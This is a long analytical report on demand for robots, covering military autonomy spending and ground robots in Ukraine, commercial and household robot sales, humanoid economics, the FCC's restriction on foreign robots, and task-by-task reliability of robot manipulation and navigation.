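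Collaborative autonomy, software that lets several machines work together, is the clearest example of spending on new autonomy. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside crewed fighters, may also count. The Congressional Research Service lists a request of about $2.6 billion for it. Together they come to $7.1 billion, a little under a tenth of the $74 billion total. This is a rough estimate, because some drones in the procurement line would come with new software, while part of the jet's budget would pay for airframes and engines. The administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Researchers could use some of it to train robot software, but the department did not set it aside for that purpose.

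The department's budget overview mentions neither manipulation nor humanoids in its summary of the $74 billion. Its examples are attack drones, counter-drone weapons, combat aircraft and a refuelling drone, all of which depend on flying or on hitting a target. Logistics money could pay for robots that load and unload supplies, but moving supplies through dangerous areas is mainly a navigation problem. The department may also fund manipulation research elsewhere in its budget, in projects too small to appear in a summary.

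Even uncrewed ground vehicles get little attention in the main programmes. The Congressional Research Service found no reconciliation money in the request for the major ground systems it tracks. Senators on the armed services committee wanted to add only about $20 million to develop uncrewed vehicles under a new combat vehicle programme.

### Ground robots in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine buys ground robots on a much larger scale. Its defence ministry planned to supply 15,000 of them in 2025, and in April 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said it would contract for another 25,000 in the first half of the year. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the same month that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, or about 240 a day. These figures are claims by a government at war, and a "mission" can be anything from a short supply run to an assault.

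Most ground robot missions involve carrying ammunition, food and water to forward positions or bringing back the wounded. Aerial drones now watch the roads for many kilometres behind the front and attack trucks on them, so using a robot to deliver supplies can save a driver's life. Other ground robots lay or clear mines, and a few carry guns. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with dozens of ground and aerial machines and no infantry. The Third Assault Brigade later reported that a robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for about six weeks, with servicing roughly every two days.

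People controlled the robots in both cases. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many ground robots in Ukraine can drive themselves, but operators steer the great majority using video from the vehicles' cameras. Many have some automatic functions, such as stopping or retracing their route when they lose the signal.

Russia has published less about its robots. In spring 2024, its forces sent small tracked vehicles with grenade launchers towards Ukrainian positions near Berdychi, and Ukrainian drones destroyed several. Earlier tests in Syria of the Uran-9, a much heavier armed robot, had already shown that remote control could fail. Operators lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for about an hour and a half.

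Radio jamming makes this problem worse. A teleoperated robot has to receive commands and send back video, and a jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. Suppose an operator and an enemy jammer are 5 kilometres apart, and a robot drives straight towards the jammer, from 1 kilometre away from the operator to 4. In open space, radio power falls with the square of distance, so the operator's signal at the robot drops to a sixteenth of its strength, while the jammer's becomes 16 times stronger. The signal is then 256 times weaker relative to the noise. Hills and buildings usually make reception even worse for a vehicle whose antenna is close to the ground.

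Onboard autonomy can help because a robot that steers itself doesn't need constant commands. The most common form on attack drones is terminal guidance, in which an operator picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone to it over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

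A gain of that size justifies a much higher price per drone. If a $500 drone hits its target 20% of the time, each hit costs $2,500 in drones. At a success rate of 70%, an army could pay $1,750 per drone and still spend $2,500 per hit. Demand for this kind of autonomy is therefore likely to last as long as the jamming does.

But both armies also counter jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video without radio. Operators of ground robots can also use cables, as well as satellite terminals and relay drones that restore a line of sight. Each makes teleoperation more dependable and so reduces the need for autonomy, though a cable can snag or break. A ground robot that drives itself also has to cope with mud, craters and debris, which a drone can fly over.

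### China and Europe

China publishes a total for defence spending but no budget line for uncrewed systems, so researchers look at contracts and public displays. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese military issued in 2020. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles were the largest category. The paper estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that figure is now old and covers much besides robots.

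At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines, and armed four-legged robots. The parade did not reveal how many of these machines were in service or how well they worked without an operator. In 2024, Chinese soldiers had displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at an exercise in Cambodia. Chinese companies were already making four-legged robots in large numbers for civilian buyers, so the army could draw on technology that commercial demand had helped to develop.

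European governments are also spending more, mostly on drones. In its defence review of June 2025, Britain promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the life of the parliament. The European Commission proposed a network of drone defences to be fully working by the end of 2027. The European Union also gave about €30 million to iMUGS, a project led by the Estonian firm Milrem Robotics to develop a standard design for uncrewed ground vehicles that can work with crewed ones. Milrem has since agreed to supply more than 150 of its tracked robots to Ukraine with Dutch funding. These vehicles can carry supplies or weapons, but few armies have asked for robots that can handle unfamiliar objects.

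### Humanoids as a test case

Large military orders for humanoids would be one of the clearest signs that military demand is speeding up general-purpose robotics, because a useful humanoid has to walk, handle objects and cope with unfamiliar places.

The best-known military supplier is Foundation, an American start-up that makes a humanoid called Phantom. It has roughly ten robots deployed, far fewer than it once planned. Its $24 million in Pentagon contracts, about 0.04% of the DAWG request, fund research, so they don't show that the armed forces have found a job that a humanoid does better than a person or a simpler machine. The company sent two robots to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. The trials may teach its engineers a lot about mud, cold and damage, but two robots can't produce as much training data as developers of robot foundation models want.

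The US Army has looked for ideas more widely through xTechHumanoid, one of its prize contests for small companies. It chose five winners from 103 entries, and several of them specialise in power or sensors and do not build complete humanoids. Backing such companies may be a sensible use of a small budget, because a humanoid that needs recharging after a few hours is of little use to a soldier. Better batteries and sensors could also help civilian robots of any shape. But the result is weak evidence that the Army thinks humanoids are ready, and even weaker evidence that it will buy any.

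The Marine Corps has awarded its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles. The contract is good evidence of demand for autonomous driving because it is an order rather than a research grant. However, a vehicle that can follow a track without a driver still needs people to load it, refuel it and change its tyres.

### Legal and policy limits

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's directive on them requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The directive exempts some systems from these reviews, including certain defensive weapons that a person supervises.

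The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, has a stricter rule and cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over decisions to strike people. China has called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition covers weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that kill indiscriminately. This leaves room for many highly autonomous systems. The laws of war apply to all these countries, so an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever software the weapon uses.

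Since 2014, governments have discussed further limits under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, so any country can veto a proposal. In 2023, the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026.

These rules concern only how a weapon selects and attacks targets, so they hardly affect supply vehicles or repair robots. The American directive does not require a person to steer a weapon all the way to its target. Terminal guidance, in which the weapon steers itself over the last stretch, can satisfy a requirement for human judgement if the operator chooses the target before the signal fails. The rules could slow work on weapons that search for targets on their own, but the software for that has little to do with folding laundry or packing boxes.

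### What carries over to general robotics

Armed forces can justify paying more for a robot than a warehouse would, because the robot may save a soldier's life. Benjamin Jensen, of CSIS, told Task & Purpose that this is one reason to send drones in place of people. A buyer who accepts high prices lets a company sell early machines and learn from making them. But there are limits to what armed forces will pay. In 2025, the US Army dropped its plan for a Robotic Combat Vehicle, and the Army's civilian head, Dan Driscoll, complained that an $800 drone could destroy a vehicle costing about $3 million.

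Cheap weapons now threaten expensive robots, which pushes armies towards machines they can afford to lose. *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, October 2025) describes a plan to buy vast numbers of disposable drones and a smaller number of capable, expensive uncrewed vehicles. A one-way attack drone has to work for perhaps half an hour, and an army may be very pleased if 70% hit their targets. The warehouse robot described earlier needs a success rate above 99% and joints that last for years. Buying more disposable drones gives makers little reason to improve either reliability or durability.

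Urgency helps most with improvements that produce results quickly. DefenseScoop quotes Whitney saying that drones and counter-drone weapons now evolve in weeks, and Ukrainian soldiers often tell manufacturers directly what failed. This pace favours improvements such as a new radio, a cable or a better tracking program. A robot hand that can handle unfamiliar objects may take years of research, so an army that expects an attack next month has good reason to spend its money on other things.

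War also produces a lot of data. By late 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about 2 million hours of video from drone crews, 20 times the 100,000 hours that the chairman of ACE Robotics gave as the whole robotics industry's total in 2026. Drone video can train software to recognise vehicles or to fly without satellite navigation, but it doesn't record how hard a gripper squeezed a bottle or how the bottle slipped. For teaching manipulation, a few thousand hours of data from robots handling objects would probably be more useful.

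Secrecy reduces the benefit further, since a firm that trains a model on classified recordings may not be allowed to use it in a civilian product. But engineers can take their experience to other employers, as many did after the DARPA races. The study of defence research across OECD countries also found that extra private research followed public money within the same industry. That result applies most directly to the roughly $7 billion in the American request that clearly pays for new autonomy, and is weaker evidence about the effect of buying existing drones.

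Military purchases may lower the cost of robots more than they improve their skills. Drones, ground vehicles and humanoids all use electric motors, batteries, cameras and computer chips, and larger orders can help suppliers cut costs as they gain production experience. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, among them the rare earths used in motor magnets. If Congress provided that money, American robot makers could gain a more secure supply, but the funding depended on the same stalled reconciliation bill. In the short run, heavy military buying could instead make scarce parts more expensive for civilian firms.

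Armies have plenty of work that requires manipulation, such as loading shells, refueling vehicles, treating wounds and changing the batteries of robots sent to the front. Large orders for machines that did these jobs without an operator would link military demand to general robotics far more directly than orders for another million drones.

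## Who buys robots commercially, and for what

Companies own millions of robots that handle objects, but nearly all work in factories that engineers have arranged around the machines. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and now use about 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Industrial and professional customers bought only about 7,000 humanoids in 2025. Households buy far more robots than factories do, mostly to clean floors. Research laboratories and public bodies buy fewer, often for reasons that have little to do with replacing workers.

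### Factories and warehouses

China installed 354,000 of the new industrial robots, or 59%. The United States came second with almost 38,500 and Japan third with about 36,200. Most of these machines do jobs that robots have done for decades. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that about 59% of the new robots handle materials or tend other machines, and 16% weld or solder. Carmakers remain the largest American buyers, with 13,500 of about 38,000 robots in the preliminary figures from IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

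A year's robot installations were worth a record $16.7 billion, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). If that sum covers the roughly 542,000 robots IFR counted for 2024, the average price was about $31,000. Buyers usually pay extra for grippers, safety fences and programming.

Orders depend heavily on where companies are building factories. Brazilian carmakers installed three times as many robots in 2025 as in 2024, and the IFR thinks Chinese investment there was the most likely reason. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, although both countries have ageing workforces. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a link between ageing and automation that may still hold over decades, but it predicts a single year's orders poorly.

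IFR expects annual installations to grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, they would take a decade to double. There is plenty of room for this growth without embodied AI. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152, so other countries could buy several times as many ordinary robots before they caught up.

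Warehouses buy a different kind of machine, one that mainly navigates and often needs a person or another machine to load it. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots and floor cleaners were the next largest groups. Most US customers now rent service robots instead of buying them. Renters can stop paying if a robot disappoints, so renewals would be better evidence of usefulness than sales, but IFR's summary does not include renewal figures.

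Humanoids have barely entered either workplace. Carmakers are testing them in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers", IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. In one pilot, BMW used a humanoid from the Californian company Figure to place sheet-metal parts for welding at its plant in South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over ten months, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is about one part every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions, so the humanoid worked in conditions rather like an ordinary industrial robot's.

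Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit for warehouses and factories, has one of the longest commercial records in the business. It sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which examined the company's filing. Nine facilities had committed to using Digit, but the company's flagship customer had only three of the robots. McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* had reported a plan to go from 1,200 robots in 2025 to 7,500 by 2027.

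Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027. That is $300,000 a robot, though the price may include software and support. The buyer is a related party, meaning it has ties to the company, so an independent customer's order would be better evidence that Digit saves its users money.

### Households

Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots in 2025, up 37% from 2024 according to IFR. That implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) put them at close to 20 million. The difference is probably because the sample of suppliers changes every year. Comparing the two reports would give growth of about 70%, but IFR strongly advises against comparing its reports.

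Most of these robots are vacuum cleaners. Lawn mowers are a smaller market but are growing by more than 300% a year, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Both machines succeed partly because their mistakes are easy to fix. If a vacuum cleaner misses a corner, it can clean the corner the next day, and if it gets stuck on a rug, its owner can lift it off. Neither needs to grasp objects. Two decades of strong demand have made robot vacuums cheaper and better at navigation, but have not produced a robot that can load a dishwasher.

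Neo, a humanoid from the American company 1X, is supposed to do such chores. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) announced that it had sold its entire first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025. However, SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* explains that customers could reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit. If 10,000 customers had paid only the deposit, 1X would have collected $2 million, compared with $200 million if they all bought the robot.

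1X opened a factory in California in April 2026 and sent the first robots built there to its laboratory and to staff to test at home. It planned to start shipping to customers by the end of the year. In November, *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, still described what the first owners would receive.

At first, people who buy Neo will get a robot that needs a lot of help. When a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with Neo in 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every task. Even with a human in control, Neo took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Neo probably can't do a task alone if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.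 For harder chores, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate the robot remotely. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that Neo will do most tasks by itself before the end of 2026, though not very well at first.

Remote work on this scale would be hard to sustain. If an operator cost $25 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 40 minutes of help a day, with nothing left for the robot. Until Neo needs less help, adding subscribers could increase 1X's losses, so the company has a strong reason to make the robot more autonomous.

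The Chinese company UBTECH has had a similar gap between orders and deliveries. It took 13,361 orders for its companion humanoid, the U1, but expected to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 in 2026, which it blamed on limited production, according to Geekweek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie*. It has not said how many customers went on to pay the full price, which starts at 119,800 yuan (about $17,000). UBTECH designed the U1 for older people and people living alone, but the first buyers were businesses that use it to greet visitors and attract customers in places such as car showrooms.

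Tesla plans to ship its humanoid robot, Optimus, to customers in 2027. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would build 10,000 that year, but a year later he spoke of several hundred, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*.

### Research laboratories

Denain and Rivière think most humanoid purchases are for research or marketing, because most of today's humanoids can do little useful work. IFR says the 7,000 humanoids it counted are full-size and for professional uses other than research and entertainment. But Bieller told Reuters that research institutions and companies wanting to generate training data had bought many of them. IFR's count therefore probably overstates how many humanoids do productive work, even though it tries to leave out research. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot-hand maker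 LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2025 and that only a few thousand were actually working.

A robot can sell without being able to do a job at a useful speed and cost, because laboratories, showrooms and factories need different things from it. A researcher may buy a robot that drops half of what it picks up in order to learn from its failures, and a car dealer may need one only to wave and attract a crowd. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* suggests looking instead at whether customers renew, how much they use the robots, and how often people have to intervene.

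Research purchases are weak evidence that robots are useful now, but they may still bring a threshold nearer because they mean more people are trying to make robots useful. Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière. McKinsey puts the price of general-purpose robots at about $15,000 to $250,000. At the lower prices, a university can buy several robots for what one used to cost, so more students can test their ideas on real hardware.

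### Public bodies

IFR classifies service robots by use, not by owner, so it gives no total for public purchases. The closest category is search, rescue and security, with 3,100 robots sold in 2024. Private security firms will have bought some of those.

Hospitals, both public and private, spend much more. Sales of surgical robots rose by 57% to 8,400 in 2025. IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* counted about 16,700 medical robots of all types for 2024, including those for rehabilitation and laboratory analysis. Hospitals can pay more than $1 million for a surgical robot because they want precision and smaller incisions, although a surgeon normally controls it from a console. Like the buyers of bomb-disposal robots for Iraq and Afghanistan, they can value a robot highly without wanting it to act alone.

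Some Chinese local governments have backed centres where people teleoperate humanoids to record training data, and UBTECH has supplied several of them. These centres add to robot sales and may improve later robots, but no customer pays for the work the humanoids do there.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Foundation, a start-up that supplies humanoids to the Pentagon, leases each robot for $100,000 a year, its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. Whether that is expensive depends on how much work the robot does. The calculation below is only illustrative, because it combines Foundation's price with the speed and working day of other robots.

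A robot that works 20 hours a day, every day of the year, runs for 7,300 hours. If it works at a quarter of human speed, it does as much as a person does in 1,825 hours. The cost of each human-equivalent hour is then:

annual cost / (hours run × speed relative to a person) = $100,000 / (7,300 × 0.25) ≈ $55

The employer breaks even if a person costs $55 an hour, including taxes and benefits. If a person costs $30 an hour, the employer breaks even only if the lease falls to about $55,000 a year or the robot reaches 46% of human speed. The table shows how the cost per human-equivalent hour changes with speed and hours if the lease stays at $100,000 a year.

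| Speed relative to a person | 20 hours a day | 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $14 | $34 |
| 50% | $27 | $68 |
| 25% | $55 | $137 |
| 10% | $137 | $342 |

A 20-hour day is optimistic for a humanoid. McKinsey reports that the best ones run for two to four hours on a battery, so a 20-hour day would take five to ten full charges. Figure's robot at BMW worked at a rate of about 1,500 hours a year. At that rate, a robot with the same lease working at a quarter of human speed would cost $267 per human-equivalent hour.

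Supervision can matter even more, because a slow robot needs more hours of it to do the same work. If one person on $30 an hour watches ten robots, supervision costs $3 for each hour a robot runs, but $12 for each human-equivalent hour. If every robot needs its own operator, that rises to $120. If the lease doesn't cover repairs, which McKinsey puts at up to $1,000 each, the weekly breakdown that Lee worried about could add $28.

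A low purchase price does not solve this problem. A $20,000 robot that kept to the 20-hour schedule for three years would cost less than $4 per human-equivalent hour before supervision, repairs and electricity. But if somebody had to steer it constantly, the employer would do better to have that person do the job instead, unless the work was dangerous or far away. For cheap humanoids, the cost threshold therefore depends mainly on reliability and autonomy.

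### Why investment runs ahead of sales

Investors valued Figure at $2.6 billion in early 2024 and at $39 billion 19 months later, when it raised more than $1 billion. Total investment in humanoids roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI had predicted that investment would tail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. It concedes that investment grew instead, but says companies may still struggle to find such a product.

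Both can be true because investors are paying for a small chance of a very large success. Suppose Figure will one day be worth either $1 trillion or nothing, and ignore any discount for the wait. A valuation of $2.6 billion then implies a 0.26% chance of success, and $39 billion implies 3.9%. The valuation has risen 15-fold, but investors still think failure is far more likely. Progress in language models could raise their estimate of the odds that much, even if no robot had done any paid work.

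A robot maker also has to pay for factories and training data before it has much to sell, so some funding must come before the evidence. Some investors have other reasons to want the industry to grow. Figure's backers include Nvidia and Qualcomm's investment arm, and both Nvidia and Qualcomm sell chips for robots.

This money gives engineers time to solve problems that customers would not pay them to work on, but it can also disappear. Argo AI, one of the self-driving companies that grew out of the DARPA races, reached a valuation of more than $7 billion and closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Agility went public in November 2026 at a value of $2.5 billion, roughly 7,000 times its annualized revenue from the first half of the year. A valuation like that reflects investors' hopes, and a forecaster who used it to measure progress would expect the threshold far too soon.

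### Chinese support and warnings of overcapacity

China's government has made robotics central to its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Thousands of regional and industry plans must follow the national one, as IFR's then president told Automate UK, so local officials have a strong incentive to support robot companies. McKinsey also mentions a $138 billion innovation fund. The government expects to raise it over about 20 years, partly from private investors, and to spend it on several technologies, so robotics will get only a fraction of it in any one year.

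In November 2025, a spokeswoman for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the country had more than 150 companies making humanoid robots and that many of their products were very similar. She warned that a flood of such products could leave less room for research.

Her warning points to a weakness in the demand argument, since subsidies can increase the number of robots without increasing the number of customers who need them. Competition between many makers lowers prices, which helps laboratories and brings a cost threshold nearer. But a company that sells near cost has little to spend on better hands or software, and investors may lose interest before its robots become useful.

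### The American measure against foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment in the United States, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorization before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The measure therefore keeps new models of foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs off the American market unless the Department of War approves them. The FCC (2026) says companies may keep importing and selling models it has already authorized, and the measure does not affect federal purchases.

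The FCC's definition covers far more than humanoids. It applies to robots that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, and have a sensor, a network connection and control software. It may include robot vacuums and mowers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). It excludes fixed industrial arms, which make up most factory robots, and drones, which the FCC had already dealt with separately.

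Whether a robot counts as foreign depends on where it comes from, regardless of who owns the manufacturer. To count as domestic, a robot must normally be made in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The law firm adds that the parts test generally does not apply to standard products already sold to the public, although these must still be made in the United States. Companies that want the Department of War's approval have until January 2028 to apply, and must submit a plan to manufacture in the United States.

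The official reasons include the risk of spying and sabotage, since somebody could watch Americans through a connected robot or take control of it. The government also wants an independent supply chain for robots because it considers one critical to "dominating on the battlefield". The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would go further and bar the Pentagon from buying humanoids linked to foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

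Military concerns are therefore shaping the commercial market even where the armed forces buy nothing. American manufacturers gain some protection from Chinese competitors, which could help them attract investment and build production experience. But American laboratories will lose access to new foreign models, including successors to the $1,600 robot dogs, unless they are approved. Foundation stands to gain from the protection but buys some parts from China. Pathak doubts that a ban will work and thinks American parts suppliers need investment more urgently.

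### Whether robots in use improve later ones

Many robot companies expect a deployment-data loop to speed up progress. Robots record what happens as they work, and the company uses the recordings to train a better model, then sends it to every robot. Better robots attract more customers, whose robots record more data. If this works, early sales could matter a great deal even when the robots are slow and unprofitable.

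1X has designed Neo around this idea. When an employee steers the robot through an unfamiliar chore, the session also provides training data for the model that controls it. Homes are useful for training because each has different objects in different places. Børnich expects people who buy Neo in 2026 to provide data in return for a robot that improves, although SMARTmania notes that owners can refuse.

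If 10,000 Neos each had an hour of remote help a day, they would record 3.65 million hours of data a year, about 36 times the ACE Robotics chairman's figure for the whole industry. At $25 an hour, the operators would cost about $91 million a year, which is a lot for a start-up but small compared with what investors have been putting into humanoids.

Warehouses provide some evidence of such a loop. In July 2025, Amazon announced an AI model that it had trained on data about the movement of goods in its warehouses, and said the model would cut its robots' travel time by 10%. The figure is Amazon's own, and it concerns choosing routes rather than handling objects.

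The evidence for humanoids is much weaker. Figure tested two versions of its model on household chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, and reported that extra training data raised the share of successful trials from 9% to 56%. It kept the other training conditions the same, so the comparison is a good test of whether more data help. But the extra data came from recordings of people, not from robots working for customers. If such recordings are enough, a company may not need early customers to improve its robots, and commercial demand would matter less than the loop suggests.

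The kind of work a robot does also affects how useful its data is. Foundation uses data from warehouses and shipyards to train robots for war zones, but it has very few robots in use. At BMW, Figure's robot repeated nearly the same movement tens of thousands of times. Recordings of this work could help engineers find rare faults and parts that wear out, but the robot probably learned little from them about folding towels.

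## What robots can do reliably, task by task

Some warehouse robots successfully pick up varied goods more than 99% of the time, while robots attempting tasks such as using a key or making a sandwich fail about half the time. Rivière and Denain compared such results for 14 tasks in their February 2026 review. For each task, they assessed the best robot's reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating limits, and ability to handle new objects and places.

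They then placed each task at one of five stages. At the "early research" stage, engineers have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" once robots can do most of it with reasonable reliability in a controlled setting. "Pilot deployment" is real-world use in a small area or a narrow role. "Production deployment" is commercial use that has proved its economic value and meets the field's safety and quality standards.

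| Setting | Task | Stage | Closest results by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Pick items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Robots at work in Amazon and Gap warehouses |
| Industry | Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | One-hour uncut run, over 95% reliable, four times slower than a person |
| Industry | Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% success with four rigid connectors, but in easily accessible ports |
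| Industry | Insert small objects | Significant limits in lab | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, typically 3 to 5 times slower than a person |
| Industry | Assemble furniture | Early research | Robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Home | Fold laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Home | Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Bed-making and tidying in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
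| Home | Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Dishwasher loading and wiping, but no robot does the whole job |
| Home | Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot has taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Home | Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Water on the leaves and the floor |
| Home | Cook simple meals | Early research | Grilled meat, omelettes and sandwiches, but no pasta or salad |
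| Navigation | Work underwater | Production | Commercial inspections at depths of up to 300 metres |
| Navigation | Deliver food | Pilot | Paid deliveries in small zones of a few cities |
| Navigation | Carry a person through a building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport in Japan |

All three navigation tasks have reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the eleven object-handling tasks has. No single robot has all the skills in the table, so the grades do not describe a general-purpose machine. Some grades are also inferred. Rivière and Denain found no official reliability figures for underwater vehicles, so they inferred a rate well above 99% from several years of commercial use. Customers might accept a lower rate, though, if the alternative is to send divers.

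### From warehouse picking to furniture

Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that moves goods in and out of storage compartments, works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right place. Such robots are estimated to be over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, based on Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists. A robot that handles 10,000 items a day would fail 100 times a day at 99% reliability and 10 times at 99.9%.

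Towels are soft and change shape, but they are all much alike. Robots from the American company Dyna Robotics folded more than 200,000 of them for ten commercial clients in three months. The quality acceptance rate was 99%, which leaves about 2,000 rejects. That rate doesn't count retries as failures if the item ends up properly folded, though they take time. In Heise's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself*, a reporter at a trade show in January 2026 watched a Dyna robot often make up to five attempts to catch a corner of a garment.

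Reliability drops when the tasks are more varied and the robot has had less practice. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models, reports attempting the challenges set by the roboticist Benjie Holson. On average, its robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks had under nine hours of training data, and the company did not do everything it could to raise the success rate, so its methods could do better than 52%. But Holson told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

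Robots are further behind at furniture assembly and cooking. In the closest attempt at assembly, a robot at Berkeley handled only one type of plank, and the final plank had special handles. Zippy, a pair of robotic arms that some chefs use, cooks meat at roughly 60% of human speed after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. That is fast enough for most kitchens, but no robot had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations. A robot that reacts too late can also burn the food, which can't be undone.

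### Why navigation came first

Small position errors do more harm in manipulation than in navigation because an error becomes a force once the robot touches something:

force = stiffness × position error

Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre. Moving 5 millimetres too far in mid-air does no harm, but if a rigid surface blocks those 5 millimetres, the arm presses on it with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. That force could break a glass or jam a plug. A softer arm presses less hard but sags more under its load.

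Contact also makes robots harder to train in simulation, where millions of attempts cost little. A simulated manipulation task needs the right masses, friction and contact behaviour, and *It Can Think* warns that simulators often get contact wrong. Navigation involves much less contact, so navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably. General-purpose language models don't remove the difficulty, since Anthropic found that they controlled robot arms far better through software trained on robot movements than when they controlled the arms directly.

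Navigation still has limits. Wheeled delivery robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road, and the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery.

### How to judge a demonstration

Editing can hide both failures and slowness. Companies often speed up videos of bedroom tidying, by as much as ten times. Even an unedited short clip reveals little about reliability. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a room together in two minutes, but a robot with almost any failure rate could succeed once. A better test is a long, uncut recording at normal speed that includes every attempt. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n, so a claim of 99% reliability requires about 300 successes in a row. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the company didn't pick its best run.

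Resets are easier to overlook. Between attempts, somebody may put the objects back where the robot handles them best. A tester can expose this by making the robot continue from wherever its last attempt left the objects, and by counting every time a person touches the robot or the objects.

A robot may also succeed only because it has trained on the same objects used in the test. Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspected that it had trained on those locks. Researchers can avoid this problem by reserving objects and rooms for testing before the experiment starts.

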